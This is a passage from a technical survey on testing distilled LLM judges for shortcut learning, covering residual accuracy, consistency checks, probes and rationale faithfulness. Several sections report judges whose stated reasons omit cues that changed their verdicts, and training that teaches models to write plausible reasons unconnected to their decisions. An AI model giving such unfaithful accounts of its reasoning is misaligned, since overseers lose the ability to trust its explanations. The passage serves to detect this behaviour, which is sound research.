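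Testing the teacher doesn't show whether the student uses a cue. GPT-4.1 and Claude Sonnet 5 had correctly picked the last step with reasoning in 361 cases, and neither model changed any of those answers to step 30 after the task-related edit. Models trained on the same runs came to depend on the cue that these two didn't follow. A panel could likewise ignore a cue that its student learns from the panel's verdicts.

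To test whether a distilled judge relies on length, the developer could pad the shorter answer until it is the longer one. If the student originally chose the longer answer and must pick one of the two, any change of verdict will favor the padded answer. The change could mean that the student follows length or that the added text disturbed its judgment. Allowing ties would help distinguish these explanations, as would the neutral edits and score records that developers can use with matched pairs.

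The ALFAgent cue was unusually reliable because one procedure produced every error. A panel's verdicts on varied answers are unlikely to contain a cue that works 99.7% of the time, so losses this large would be surprising in a distilled judge.

### Scoring the student where the cue fails

Residual accuracy is the student's accuracy on the items that a restricted-input predictor gets wrong. When the panel's verdicts are the correct answers, it measures the student's agreement with the panel on those items.

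Suppose a predictor that sees only length agrees with the panel on 80% of items, and two students each agree with it on 88%. One student is right on 97.5% of the items that length gets right and 50% of the rest:

0.8 × 0.975 + 0.2 × 0.5 = 88%

The other is right on 88% of both groups:

0.8 × 0.88 + 0.2 × 0.88 = 88%

Both students agree with the panel on 88% of items, eight points more than the predictor. Only residual accuracy distinguishes them, at 50% for the first and 88% for the second. If length matched the panel's verdict on only half of some new items, and each student remained as accurate as before on both the matching and non-matching items, the first student's agreement would fall to about 74% and the second's would stay at 88%.

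The developer doesn't need to edit any answers for this test, but does need enough panel verdicts. With 100 test items, length would predict the wrong verdict on only about 20, and the 38-point gap between the students would have a margin of error of about 26 points. With 1,000 items, the margin would be about 8 points, and the verdicts would cost about $62 at the price of Wang and colleagues' jury.

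Residual accuracy was no help on ALFAgent, because the rule based on the end of the reasoning missed only one run. It was more useful on AFTraj, a benchmark of 163 failures that mixes planted errors with mistakes agents made on their own. GPT-4.1 and a classifier that saw only the words of the current step each found 82 of the errors, but only 36 were the same. GPT-4.1 found 46 of the 81 errors the classifier missed, a residual accuracy of 56.8%, so it wasn't just picking up the same words.

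High residual accuracy doesn't make a judge good overall. In 168 runs of an agent that analyses videos, GPT-4.1 found 60% of the errors missed by a rule that always blames the final step. It also missed 39 errors that the rule found, and finished seven points behind. Xu and Gao therefore report both sides of the comparison:

judge's accuracy − predictor's accuracy = G − L

G is the share of all items that only the judge gets right, and L is the share that only the predictor gets right. In the invented example, G is 10% and L is 2% for the first student, while G is 17.6% and L is 9.6% for the second. The second student would be the safer choice if length might stop predicting the verdict, even though it makes more mistakes on items where length predicts the verdict correctly.

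A student can have low residual accuracy without relying on a shortcut. The items where length misleads may be harder for any judge, and they also contain a disproportionate share of the panel's chance errors. Suppose length matches the panel's usual verdict on 80% of items, and the panel reverses its usual verdict by chance on 4%. Most of these reversals fall on items where length matches the usual verdict, and they make length wrong on those items. About 14% of the items that length gets wrong would then be panel errors, and a student that always gave the panel's usual verdict would have a residual accuracy of only 86%. The developer can estimate this ceiling by running the panel again on the items that length gets wrong.

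Xu and Gao's remaining test, aggregation, checks whether a ranking of judges depends on the mix of items or on the metric. On AFTraj, the word-based classifier beat GPT-4.1 on planted errors, 65.7% to 48.1%, but lost on natural ones, 20.0% to 54.5%. They tied overall only because the benchmark contains about twice as many planted errors as natural ones. A student and a cheaper alternative could tie in the same way if one did better on chat and the other on mathematics, so the developer should recalculate each one's agreement with the expensive process for the mix of items that the student will judge.

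On Aegis, a benchmark in which the judge names all the agents at fault in a conversation, the choice of metric determined whether GPT-4.1 clearly outscored a rule that blames everyone. On a measure that gives partial credit, the rule scored 49.2% and GPT-4.1 scored 50.0%. When only a completely correct list counted, the rule scored 1.5% and GPT-4.1 scored 20.7%. The same problem could arise with a student that lists the defects in an answer, since it might earn partial credit by flagging everything.

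### Consistency checks that a shortcut can pass

A judge that always picks the longer answer would perfectly pass the order-swap test that Qian and colleagues gave their student.

*Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?* introduces Sage, a set of tests that measure only consistency and so need no correct answers. Sage has 650 questions with six answers each, and the judge compares all 15 pairs of answers to each question in both orders. Sage measures the share of pairs on which the two verdicts conflict, and the smallest number of verdicts that would have to change for the judge's preferences to form a ranking. If a judge prefers A to B, B to C and C to A, for example, at least one of those preferences would have to change.

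Always picking the longer answer, or the one with more commas, gives a perfect score on both measures, because the winner is the same in either order and all six answers can be ranked by length or comma count.

Score-only students pass these checks whatever they have learned, because they score each answer separately and the scores always form a ranking. The checks are informative only for students that read both answers together.

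A judge that fails consistency tests has made at least one mistake, because contradictory verdicts can't all be correct. The minimum number of verdicts that would have to change to produce a consistent ranking is therefore a lower bound on the number of mistakes. But the judge could still be wrong about every pair when that bound is zero.

Sage's results show that consistency is a useful guide to accuracy among general models. Across 13 of them, how often verdicts conflicted between the two answer orders had a rank correlation of 0.80 with error rates on the adversarial part of LLMBar, where the worse answer looks better on the surface, and 0.89 with error rates on RewardBench 2 questions. Weaker general models probably tend to be both less accurate and less consistent.

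Training on verdicts could break this link, because steadily applying any learned rule makes a student more consistent. Sage also compared six fine-tuned judges with the models they were built from. On the harder set of answers, conflicts fell by 21–35% for five of them and rose by 10% for the sixth. The improvement may well reflect better judgment, but relying more steadily on surface cues would also have made the five judges more consistent.

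A verdict can be wrong even if it stays the same when the order of the answers is swapped. *Will the Judge Flip?* (Shaik, Villuri and Doboli, 2026) tested four small open models on 534 pairs from JudgeBench. The original verdict was right 47–51% of the time, depending on the model, when the swap changed it, and only 60–69% of the time when it didn't. Similarly, the verdicts of Qian and colleagues' student were 83% consistent after a swap, which shows that order seldom decided them but doesn't show what did.

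Order-swap tests are more useful for choosing a teacher, because a verdict that changes with the order adds noise to the student's training labels. In Sage, combining the verdicts of three weaker models reduced conflicts by 13% on easy comparisons and 4% on hard ones, compared with the best of the three. Debate among several copies of Qwen3-4B raised the conflict rate on easy comparisons from 12.9% to 33.4%. With a larger model, debate increased conflicts on easy comparisons and reduced them on hard ones.

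People aren't a perfect standard for consistency either. When different graduate students judged the two orders of each hard pair in Sage, their verdicts conflicted 33% of the time. This figure includes ordinary disagreement between people.

### What probes of internal activations can add

If the student's weights are available, the developer can also examine the student with a probe, a small classifier trained on its activations (the numbers a model computes internally as it reads its input). A probe can show that the activations contain certain information, but the student may not use that information in its verdict.

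Shaik and colleagues trained probes to predict, from a single ordering of two answers, whether a judge would change its verdict if the answers were swapped. Given one pair whose verdict flipped and one whose verdict didn't, the probes rated the first as more likely to flip 62–85% of the time, depending on the judge. They did better than a predictor that combined the judge's stated confidence, its verdict probabilities, the lengths of the answers and its original choice. They also worked on a second benchmark without further training. A developer could use such a probe to decide which pairs to judge in both orders, although Shaik and colleagues didn't measure how much computation this would save.

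A probe can also suggest whether a student lacks the information it needs or has it but doesn't use it. In *Opening LLM Judges*, Mukherjee and Sitaram (2026) tested 50 open models as judges on the adversarial part of LLMBar. The judges agreed with the human labels 45.6% of the time. Probes trained on the judges' activations and the same labels agreed with them 84.6% of the time.

Probes can also rely on shortcuts. The worse answers in this set tend to be longer, and a rule that always picks the shorter answer is right 79.9% of the time. When Mukherjee and Sitaram removed the influence of length and eight other surface features from the activations, the probes' accuracy fell to 68.6%, compared with 50.7% for probes trained on shuffled labels. The judges' activations therefore contained information about quality that was not reflected in their verdicts, but much less than the probes' original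 accuracy suggests. Some of the remaining accuracy could also come from unmeasured surface features.

Across eight benchmarks, probes tended to improve more on the judges' verdicts where length better predicted the human label (rank correlation 0.90). Mukherjee and Sitaram take this as a guide to where verdicts are least reliable and probes most worthwhile. However, a probe can also gain most from learning to use length on those benchmarks, so controls for surface features matter most there.

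A standard probe on the last layer adds little for a score-only student, because training has already fitted the student's own final layer to the panel's verdicts. A probe could add more if the developer trained it on earlier layers or on pairs where the cues don't predict the verdict.

Researchers can test whether activations affect a verdict by changing them while the model runs. In *Inside the Unfair Judge*, Xu, Li and colleagues (2026) wrote versions of the same answer with and without cues such as claimed authorship, extra length and invented citations. They found directions in which these cues shifted the judges' activations. Adding such a direction while a judge read an unedited answer reproduced the biased score, and subtracting it while the judge read an edited answer restored the original score. Random changes of the same size had about a tenth of the effect.

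This is stronger evidence than a probe gives, because it shows that changing the activations changes the score. It doesn't show that the judge normally reaches its biased scores this way, and Xu and colleagues don't claim that it does. Mukherjee and Sitaram, who also changed activations in 41 judges, likewise claim to show that the activations contain information about the preferred answer and that changing them can alter a verdict, but not that a judge used that information to reach its verdict. They also warn that a common method for attributing a verdict to parts of a network often picks different parts from those whose removal changes the verdict.

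Xu and colleagues could find these directions only because they had already chosen the cues and written matched versions of the answers. A simple predictor based on the activations could then flag biased scores on three benchmarks it hadn't been trained on. Given one answer whose score a cue had lowered and one whose score had not dropped, it told them apart 82% of the time, compared with about 63% for a predictor that used only the text.

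## Checking whether the written reasoning decides the verdict

A trace-trained student produces written reasons, so a developer can look for shortcuts by reading them instead of examining activations. This works only if the verdict depends on those reasons, because a student that always picks the longer answer can still produce reasons that cite accuracy.

The quality of the written reasons is separate from whether they decide the verdict. A student model might correctly describe an arithmetic mistake and still return the same verdict it would have returned if it had missed the mistake. Another might write that answer B wins because it has bullet points and base its verdict on that, in which case the reason is poor but reveals the shortcut.

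Most of the evidence below concerns general models prompted to judge or judges trained on human preferences, and some concerns models that solve problems instead of judging answers. None of it comes from models trained to reproduce a panel's judgments.

### Comparing a judge's reasons with people's

Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Outcome Accuracy is Not Enough*, measured how many of the reasons that people give for a preference also appear in a judge's rationale. They used HelpSteer3, a collection of answer pairs for which experts recorded a preference and explained it. GPT-5 split each explanation into separate, concrete points, and they kept the pairs with three to seven points. The judge then listed five reasons before giving its verdict, and another model scored how well each reason matched each human point, from 0 to 1. Their measure, rationale consistency, is

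RC = (1/N) × Σ Sₖ / Hₖ

where N is the number of pairs, Hₖ is the number of human points for pair k, and Sₖ is the highest total score from matching each reason to at most one point. Without that last restriction, a single vague remark could earn credit for several points.

In one example, a user asked for advertisements for a product called Tips, with a 100-character limit and the idea of playing a game in advance to relieve stress. The experts preferred answer B and made four points: answer A left out the product's name, used hashtags and exceeded 100 characters, while B left out the idea of playing in advance. Two OpenAI models, o3 and o3-mini, also chose B. The larger model, o3, matched three of the four points: it checked the lengths, noticed the missing name and noted B's omission. The reasons o3-mini gave were that B had a heading promising fewer than 100 characters, used emoji and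 labelled its options clearly. These matched none of the experts' points, and o3-mini accepted the heading without checking B's length.

The two models also had similar accuracy across the whole test, but o3-mini's rationale consistency was almost 50% lower. The best of the 19 models tested scored only about 0.4. A judge can give a sound reason that the expert didn't mention, so a score of 0.4 doesn't mean that 60% of its reasons were wrong. A score of 1 isn't a realistic target, because two careful people would also list different points.

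Rationale consistency measures only how many human points the judge recovers, so a judge could raise its score by listing more reasons. Wang, Liu and colleagues prevented this in their tests by fixing the number at five. *EnGRICH* (2026) instead uses a score that falls with every unmatched claim:

F1 = 2M / (a + h)

Here M is the total matching score, a is the number of claims the judge makes, and h is the number of human points. A judge that matches three of four human points with five claims scores 67%. If it makes twenty claims to match the same three points, it scores 25%, but its rationale consistency is still 75%.

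Wang, Liu and colleagues call a correct verdict with incorrect reasons "deceptive alignment". In AI safety, the term usually refers to a model that behaves well during training so that it can later pursue goals that differ from its developers'. The o3-mini example shows a judge that reached the right verdict from surface cues, and nothing in it suggests a hidden goal.

### Why correct verdicts often come with flawed reasons

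Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback*, measured how often correct answers come with flawed reasoning in mathematics and in judging. They had Gemini 2.5 Pro check models' solutions to mathematics problems against reference solutions, and judges' critiques against the experts' comments in HelpSteer3. Correct mathematics answers almost never came with invalid reasoning, but correct verdicts came with a flawed critique 26% of the time for Gemini 2.5 Pro itself, 34% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 44% for a trained 7-billion-parameter judge.

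In one example, the judge writes that two answers about the French Revolution are both accurate and picks the better organised one. This is the right choice, but the human critic made it because the other answer contained historical errors.

The difference between the two tasks comes from the number of possible answers. In the earlier example, the student can find the decisive flaw in only half of all pairs. If it guesses in the rest, a third of its correct verdicts are lucky. If it picks the longer answer instead, its accuracy rises from 75% to 90%, but 44% of its correct verdicts are not based on a sound reason. By contrast, if a model solves half of a set of mathematics problems and guesses among 1,000 plausible answers to each of the others, only about 0.1% of its correct answers are lucky.

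A shortcut therefore raises both the judge's accuracy and the share of its correct verdicts that lack a good reason. It also means a filter on verdicts, like the one Qian and colleagues used for *JudgePanel*, removes far fewer badly reasoned traces than the same filter would on mathematical answers.

The percentages depend on how Wang, Wang and colleagues identified flawed critiques. A critique that made a valid point the experts had left out could count as flawed. They checked the method on only 49 human-labelled critiques.

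### What happens to the reasons during training

Reinforcement learning that rewards only correct verdicts gives a judge no incentive to keep its reasons accurate. Wang, Liu and colleagues trained one copy of a model this way and found that its rationale consistency fell from 25% to 21% on HelpSteer3, and from 24% to 17% on creative writing, which it hadn't trained on. The share of its reasons that praised one answer without comparing it to the other rose from 18% before training to 62% afterwards.

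They trained another copy with a combined reward:

R = R_rationale × R_outcome

R_outcome is 1 for a correct verdict and 0 for a wrong one. R_rationale is higher when the judge matches more of the human points and lists the matching reasons earlier. If there are four human points and the judge's first and third reasons match two of them, R_rationale is (1/1 + 2/3) / 4 = 0.42. If the fourth and fifth reasons are the ones that match, it drops to (1/4 + 2/5) / 4 = 0.16. The two parts are multiplied, so their product is 0 when the verdict is wrong, even if the reasons are good.

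The combined reward raised rationale consistency on HelpSteer3 to 37% and almost eliminated one-sided praise. It also improved the verdicts. A judge built on Qwen3-14B scored 79.1% on JudgeBench and 86.7% on RM-Bench, compared with 70.0% and 83.6% after training on verdicts alone. On creative writing, however, rationale consistency rose only from 24% to 25%. Much of the gain on HelpSteer3 may therefore come from learning what that dataset's experts tend to mention.

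Verdict-only training doesn't always make reasons worse. In *R-Align*, Lai, Huang and colleagues (2026) measured the share of correct verdicts whose rationale missed the main point of a reference explanation. On HelpSteer3, verdict-only training raised this share from 40% to 47% for a 14-billion-parameter model but barely changed it for an 8-billion-parameter model (46% to 45%). Rewarding a verdict only when its reasons also matched the reference lowered the share to 29% for the larger model and 35% for the smaller one.

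A student that imitates a panel's traces and is then trained with reinforcement learning, as *JudgePanel*'s was, could therefore become more accurate while losing some of the reasoning it had copied. Developers should measure the quality of the student's reasoning again after reinforcement learning.

When Wang, Liu and colleagues also tried rewarding the judge only for its reasons, it produced verdicts that contradicted them. It had learned to write the kind of reasons people give without basing its verdicts on them, so a high score for the reasons can't show that they decide the verdict.

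### Checking reasons without a human reference

Asking a model directly whether a critique is correct is unreliable. Comparing the critique with a human's was more accurate, but few datasets include human explanations. On the 49 labelled critiques, Gemini 2.5 Pro was right 73% of the time when asked directly and 94% of the time when it checked how many of the human critic's points the critique covered. The cheaper GPT-5 mini was right 49% of the time when asked directly and 86% of the time with its best method of comparison.

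DECERT, which Sun, Bai and colleagues (2026) describe in *Judging the Justification*, replaces that one broad question with narrower ones. It splits a rationale into claims and gives it three scores:

- Soundness measures whether the cited evidence supports each claim and whether each conclusion follows from earlier claims. If a premise fails, everything that depends on it fails too.
- Coverage measures how many of the important differences between the answers the rationale mentions. A separate model lists these differences without seeing the rationale or the verdict.
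- Decision support measures whether the verified claims are enough to justify the verdict.

To calculate decision support, DECERT gives each criterion a weight w and a value d, which is 1 if the rationale establishes that answer A is better, −1 if B is better and 0 for an explicit tie. If the rationale doesn't mention a criterion, d could be anything from −1 to 1. DECERT assumes the least favourable values and computes

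B = lowest possible value of Σ w × d, for a verdict in favour of A

with a score of (1 + B) / 2. For code, correctness has a weight of 0.40, following instructions 0.25, completeness 0.20 and clarity 0.15. Suppose a rationale establishes that A is more correct and B is clearer, says nothing else and chooses A. Then B is 0.40 − 0.15 − 0.25 − 0.20 = −0.20, and the score is 0.40. The verdict may be right, but the stated reasons don't guarantee it. If the rationale also establishes that A follows the instructions better, B rises to 0.30 and the score to 0.65.

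The overall quality of a rationale is the cube root of the product of the three scores, so one very low score pulls it down even when the other two are high. Sun and colleagues sampled eight judgments for each pair of answers, three from GPT-4o and five from Qwen3-8B, and trained students to prefer the better ones. When all eight verdicts were correct, the training pair consisted of the best and worst rationales. Adding such pairs to verdict-only training raised a student's accuracy from 39.1% to 42.6% on JudgeBench and from 46.7% to 52.9% on RM-Bench. A verdict counted as right only if it was correct in both answer orders. The student's reasons also came closer to the points people made in HelpSteer3, although DECERT never used human explanations.

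Sun and colleagues then tested whether the judge's reasons change when the answers do. They changed an important fact about one answer in each of 1,000 pairs, for example by removing an error. A Llama-based judge updated its assessment of that fact 64.5% of the time before DECERT training and 88.9% afterwards. It repeated a claim that was no longer true 34.0% of the time before training and 11.1% afterwards. This shows that its rationale depends more on the answers' content after training, but it doesn't show that its verdict depends on the rationale. Sun and colleagues don't claim that the rationales reflect the judge's underlying decision process.

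### When the reasons leave out the cue

If a cue changes a judge's verdict and the judge never mentions it, the stated reasons are at best incomplete. In *The Judge Who Never Admits*, Marioriyad, Asgari and colleagues (2026) tested six general models for this, using 100 pairs of answers to factual questions and 100 pairs of creative stories. After each pair, they added a sentence about each text, such as one dating it to 1950 or 2025. They then swapped the sentences and asked for a verdict again.

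They recorded how much more often the judge chose a text when it carried one label than when it carried the other, and how often the rationale referred to the label, which they call the cue acknowledgment rate. These are some of their results:

| Judge | Texts | Label favored by a positive shift | Shift (points) | Rationales that mention the cue (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | Factual | Written in 2025, not 1950 | 30 | 0 |
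| Qwen3-235B | Factual | Written in 2025, not 1950 | 32 | 57 |
| Claude 3 Haiku | Stories | Written in 2025, not 1950 | 71 | 0 |
| Qwen3-235B | Stories | Educated author | 74 | 13 |
| Qwen3-235B | Factual | Black author, not White | −3 | 46 |

Averaged across all cues, the shift was about 18 points for factual answers and 23 for stories. The judges mentioned the cue in 10% of their rationales for factual answers and 2% for stories. *The Silent Judge* (Mari Oriyad, Rohban and Soleymani), an earlier study with two judges, found that the judges attributed such verdicts to the quality of the content instead of the cue.

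The last row of the table shows the opposite mismatch. Qwen3 often mentioned the author's ethnicity, but its verdicts showed no consistent preference. *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) notes that a model may repeat a hint only to reject it, or may repeat it and still reason independently. Counting mentions therefore can't establish whether a hint affected the answer. Automatic detectors of acknowledged influence can also make serious errors. Human annotators agreed with only 36% of the cases that a detector based on a small open model flagged as influenced by a hint, compared with 80% for a GPT-4o detector.

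The acknowledgment rate also includes rationales for verdicts that the cue didn't change. A developer would learn more by reading only the rationales for verdicts that changed and checking whether they cite the cue as a reason.

Marioriyad and colleagues prompted these judges to give the chosen answer first and the reason afterwards, so the written reason couldn't have influenced the verdict. Their results show that explanations written after the verdict omit cues that influenced it. A trace-trained student, which reasons first, might mention such cues more often, or might omit them just as often.

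Training can also discourage a student from mentioning the cues that influence it. *Are DeepSeek R1 And Other Reasoning Models More Faithful?* (2025) used GPT-4o as a reward model to compare responses that acknowledged a cue's influence with responses that didn't. GPT-4o chose the responses that didn't in 63–71% of cases, depending on which model wrote them. If a developer has a judge pick the most convincing panel traces for training, the judge may discard those in which a panel member acknowledges that style influenced the verdict. The student would then see fewer examples of a cue being named.

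A cue can affect the explanation even when the verdict stays the same. *Faithful or Fabricated?* describes a test in which a judge sees the same two summaries once without labels and once with false labels about which kind of system wrote each. If the verdict doesn't change, the test measures how much the explanation changed by comparing numerical representations of the two explanations. Because explanations vary between runs, a developer would need to subtract the difference between two unlabeled runs from this measurement.

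### Changing the reasoning to see whether the verdict follows

A more direct test changes the rationale but not the question or answers. A developer who can run the student's weights can start the student's output with an altered rationale and have the student complete the verdict. They can cut the rationale short, insert a mistake or replace it with an argument for the other answer.

Researchers running this check should first remove any sentence that names a winner from the reasoning, because the student might copy it. *Cherry-pick Override* (2026) describes this problem in judges that write their reasoning before a verdict field. Such a judge has already committed to a verdict in the text and only copies it into the field, so the probabilities at that field don't show whether the judge seriously considered another option.

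*CRoS* (2026) points out that cutting reasoning also removes information, so a changed answer may mean only that the model had less information to use. When researchers rewarded models for changing their answers after a cut, the models tended to put less useful information in their reasoning, which made their final answers closer to guesses. Rewarding models for changing their answers after a mistake was inserted made them explore and correct themselves less. These measures are therefore safer to use for testing models than for training them.

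A judge can also notice an inserted mistake and keep its verdict for that reason. *Decoding the Critique Mechanism in Large Reasoning Models* (2026) reports that a distilled mathematics model sometimes reached the correct answer even after the experimenters corrupted its reasoning. The model might have remembered answers to public problems, so the experimenters also prepared new versions with different names and numbers. A judge that keeps its verdict after a false claim about drying shirts may have ignored the rationale or noticed the mistake. Letting it continue writing can show whether it corrects the claim.

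Replacing the whole argument avoids some of these difficulties, especially if the developer changes a cue at the same time. Suppose a student sees 200 pairs in four versions, in which the rationale argues for A or B and either A or B is longer. These invented figures show how often it chooses A:

| | A is longer | B is longer |
|---|---|---|
| Rationale argues for A | 95% | 70% |
| Rationale argues for B | 40% | 15% |

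Changing the rationale moves the verdict by 55 points, and changing which answer is longer moves it by 25. The student's verdict usually follows the rationale, but answer length also affects the verdict directly.

This test would miss a shortcut that affects the rationale itself. A student might write a favourable rationale because an answer is long, then base its verdict entirely on that rationale. To detect this, the developer can pad answers and measure how often the verdict changes, first when the student writes a new rationale and then when it is given the original one. If padding changes 20% of verdicts in the first case and 5% in the second, most of the effect comes through the rationale.

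Asking the student to explain its verdict afterwards can't replace these tests. In *Reasoning Traces Shape Outputs but Models Won't Say So* (2026), experimenters inserted a hint into a model's reasoning that led it to leave an expected item out of a list, then asked why the item was missing. They sorted the replies by whether they disclosed the hint's influence, gave an invented reason or avoided the question. As the title indicates, the inserted text affected the answers, but the replies generally didn't disclose this.

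### When the student reaches its verdict

If the student reached a verdict before writing its rationale, the rationale can't have decided that verdict. The developer can look for this by stopping the student at several points and checking which verdict it would give.

Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *When Confidence Rises Too Early*, used this idea to detect shortcuts in models that solve mathematics and coding problems. After each step of the reasoning, they made the model begin its final answer and measured how concentrated its probabilities were, using entropy:

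H = −Σ p log₂ p

where p is the probability of each possible continuation. For a judge with two possible verdicts, even odds give an entropy of 1 bit, and a 95% preference for one verdict gives 0.29.

In some experiments, Zhang and colleagues told the model that a Stanford professor favoured a certain answer, which was the correct one. If the model answered correctly with this hint but not without it, they counted its reasoning as a shortcut. In other experiments, they trained a model on problems in which a less obvious pattern gave away the answer. The model's confidence tended to be high from the start when it used a shortcut and to rise gradually when it didn't.

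The method identified the shortcut 78% of the time with the professor's hint and 87% with the hidden pattern when given one trace of each kind from a 3-billion-parameter model on mathematics problems. On code, it was less accurate, at 64% and 77%. It generally did better than having GPT-4o read the reasoning. On mathematics with the professor's hint, it scored 0.73 on a measure that counts both missed shortcuts and false alarms, while GPT-4o scored 0.64. Asking the model whether its answer would pass did worse than guessing in several settings.

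High early confidence can be appropriate in a judge, for example when one answer is blank. Shortcut learning is better tested by whether the early verdict changes with a surface cue and whether the reasoning that follows can overturn it. Suppose the student's verdict before writing matches its final verdict in 92% of pairs, so the reasoning changed the verdict in the other 8%. If 6 of those 8 points were corrections and 2 were new mistakes, the reasoning added 4 points of accuracy. Comparing the early and final verdicts also detects a preference that is present from the start but missing from the written reasoning, which *JudgePanel*'s count of changed votes can't do.

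The early verdict also needs a control. A student that has always written a rationale first may give unreliable verdicts when a developer interrupts it, simply because the format is unfamiliar. A large difference between its early and final verdicts could therefore make the reasoning seem to contribute more than it does.

Mukherjee and Sitaram looked for the point of decision in the network instead of the text. They ran each judge on a pair of answers, copied in activations from a run with the answers swapped, and recorded the earliest layer at which this reversed the verdict for most pairs. The result is approximate because they tested only ten depths on a handful of pairs per judge. It shows where in the network information can change a verdict at the moment of decision, but not whether an earlier sentence in the rationale put that information there.

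### Copying the panel's reasons or only its way of writing

A student can closely learn the form of its teacher's reasoning. *Distillation, Self-Training, and the Fragility of Learned Chemical Reasoning* (2026) trained Qwen3-8B on 40,000 chemistry reasoning traces written by a larger model, Kimi K3. Before training, Qwen reconsidered something in every trace. Kimi did so in 10.6% of its traces, and Qwen did so in 12.6% after training. Kimi had been shown the recorded product of each reaction and told to write concisely under fixed headings, and either could explain why it seldom reconsidered. Qwen learned the same habit even though it had to find the answer itself.

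*Marco-o1 v2* (2025) describes small distilled models that imitate the long reasoning of larger ones but repeat themselves or reconsider so much that they never give an answer. In medicine, *Better Accuracies, Worse Reasoning* (2026) found that distillation improved a model's answers but made its individual reasoning steps less reliable, with error rates rising by 16 to 20 percentage points for several kinds of step. The distilled model's reasoning contained more errors even when both it and the original model answered correctly. Similarly, a student of a panel could agree with the panel more often after training while writing more false claims.

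Comparing the student's reasons with human ones wouldn't settle whether the student has learned the panel's reasons, because the panel may have reached its verdict for reasons that people didn't mention. Even the best individual models match only about 40% of human points, so a student that perfectly copied a panel of these models might also score poorly. A student could also match the human points on a pair that its panel had decided for different reasons.

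The closest published comparison is by Lai and colleagues, who checked judges' reasons against reference explanations written by Gemini 3 Pro. Gemini based the references for HelpSteer3 on several annotators' comments, and wrote those for the two other test sets after seeing the correct verdict. Two judges had nearly the same accuracy on HelpSteer3, but their reasons failed to match the references in 59% of one judge's correct verdicts and 40% of the other's. Gemini's own figure was 5.6%, the lowest of all, but it had also written the references and done the matching. The test also doesn't measure how closely the two judges imitate their teachers, because Gemini wrote the references for this test and wasn't the teacher of either judge.

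A developer with access to the panel could use its traces as the reference and score the student with the same matching method. The panel won't give identical reasons every time, so the developer should run it twice on each item and measure how well the reasons from the two runs match. If the two runs match on 70% of points, a student that matches the panel on 65% has learned nearly all that it could. At the price of the jury in *Reasoning Jury*, two runs on 500 items would cost about $62, not counting the matching.

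The reference should include the arguments that the panel rejected, marked as rejected. Otherwise a student could earn credit for repeating an argument that the final judge overruled, such as the first speaker's preference for the clearer answer in the shirt example. The developer also needs to check separately whether the reasons are true. A student that repeated the false claim about Python's bin function from *JudgePanel*'s coding example would match the panel on that point and still be wrong.

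## Trying the student on new questions, newer models and other formats

A shortcut that goes unnoticed on held-out data similar to the training data can show up when the data change. In the earlier worked example, agreement fell from 90% to 75% or 60%. A developer can look for such drops by testing the student on items that differ from its training data in a known way. Unlike a matched-pair test, this doesn't require the developer to guess the cue first.

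The cues that stop working depend on what changes.

| What changes | Correlations likely to break | Correlations likely to survive |
|---|---|---|
| Questions | Remembered answers and phrases tied to particular questions | Length, formatting and other habits of the models that wrote the answers |
| Models that write the answers | Polish, length or hedging that separated good answers from bad ones in training | Features that make answers to these questions better whoever writes them |
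| Grading format | Rules that need two answers, such as picking the longer one | Preferences for a style within a single answer |
| Subject | Links between quality and features such as headings, citations or completeness | Habits of the models, if the same ones write the answers |

New questions alone are therefore a weak test for a length shortcut, because the same models are still writing the answers.

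Most of the evidence comes from judges that learned from GPT-4, GPT-4o or human labels. Only *JudgePanel* includes a comparison with a true panel, and that comparison is limited.

### Judges trained on older models' answers

Singh, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *On the Shelf Life of Fine-Tuned LLM-Judges*, changed the questions and the answers separately. They took DeepScaleR, a set of 40,000 competition-style mathematics problems with known answers, and had nine open models attempt each problem 20 times. Four older or smaller models were right 17–26% of the time, and five newer or larger ones were right 42–50% of the time. They used the weaker group's answers as the old answers and the stronger group's as the new ones.

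Each test pair contains a right and a wrong answer by the same model, so a judge can't succeed by recognising which model wrote which answer. GPT-4o judged the training pairs several times with explanations, and its judgments were checked against the known answers. Three open models were then trained on these judgments in three ways: supervised fine-tuning (SFT), which teaches a model to imitate the correct judgments; direct preference optimization (DPO), which makes a correct judgment more likely relative to an incorrect one; and a combination of the two.

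Each test set has 2,500 pairs, and a verdict counts only if it is right in both answer orders, so a judge that flips a coin each time would score 25%. If A is accuracy, J_old is a judge trained on old answers and J_new is one trained on new answers, the main measures are

future-proofing = A_new(J_old) − A_old(J_old)

refresh advantage = A_new(J_new) − A_new(J_old)

backward compatibility = A_old(J_new) − A_old(J_old)

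question generalization = A_unseen(J) − A_seen(J)

where the subscript of A gives the kind of item in the test. The seen questions appeared in training, but the answers to them are newly sampled. The other three measures use unseen questions.

The table gives these differences in percentage points, calculated from the raw scores on DeepScaleR. The last column is for judges trained on old answers. The rows marked "none" show the same models before any training as judges.

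| Model | Training | Future-proofing | Refresh advantage | Backward compatibility | Question generalization |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | None | −3.0 | | | −1.7 |
| | SFT | −4.2 | +0.3 | −1.9 | −2.1 |
| | DPO | −5.5 | +7.0 | +0.2 | −4.5 |
| | SFT and DPO | −3.2 | +4.0 | −0.9 | −4.9 |
| Ministral-8B | None | −4.7 | | | −0.1 |
| | SFT | −4.0 | +2.0 | −3.3 | −2.1 |
| | DPO | −1.6 | +4.3 | +0.7 | −4.6 |
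| | SFT and DPO | −3.5 | +7.6 | +2.1 | −4.7 |
| Mistral-24B | None | −2.7 | | | −0.3 |
| | SFT | −0.9 | +1.1 | −1.6 | −4.7 |
| | DPO | −3.2 | +4.4 | −2.3 | −8.0 |
| | SFT and DPO | −6.2 | +5.9 | −2.9 | −5.5 |

All nine judges trained on old answers did worse on new ones, and training on new answers helped in every case. For example, Mistral-24B with both methods scored 71.4% on old answers and 65.2% on new ones after training on old answers. After training on new answers instead, it scored 68.5% on old answers and 71.1% on new ones. Switching to new training answers never lowered a judge's score on old answers by more than 3.3 points.

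The changes were smaller on MMLU-Pro, a set of college-level multiple-choice questions, where Singh and colleagues trained two of the three models. The old judges lost 0.1 to 1.8 points on new answers, and training on new answers added 1.3 to 4.4 points.

Updating an old judge would take less compute than training a new one. Singh and colleagues gave the DPO judges trained on old mathematics answers one more pass of training on new answers. On unseen questions, the updated judges still scored about four points below those trained on new answers from the start, so the raw scores don't support the paper's conclusion that updating largely removes the advantage of starting again. Ministral-8B didn't improve on new answers (54.9% before the update and 54.8% after). The difference between its scores on old and new answers shrank only because it became worse at judging old ones.

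### Harder answers or a shortcut?

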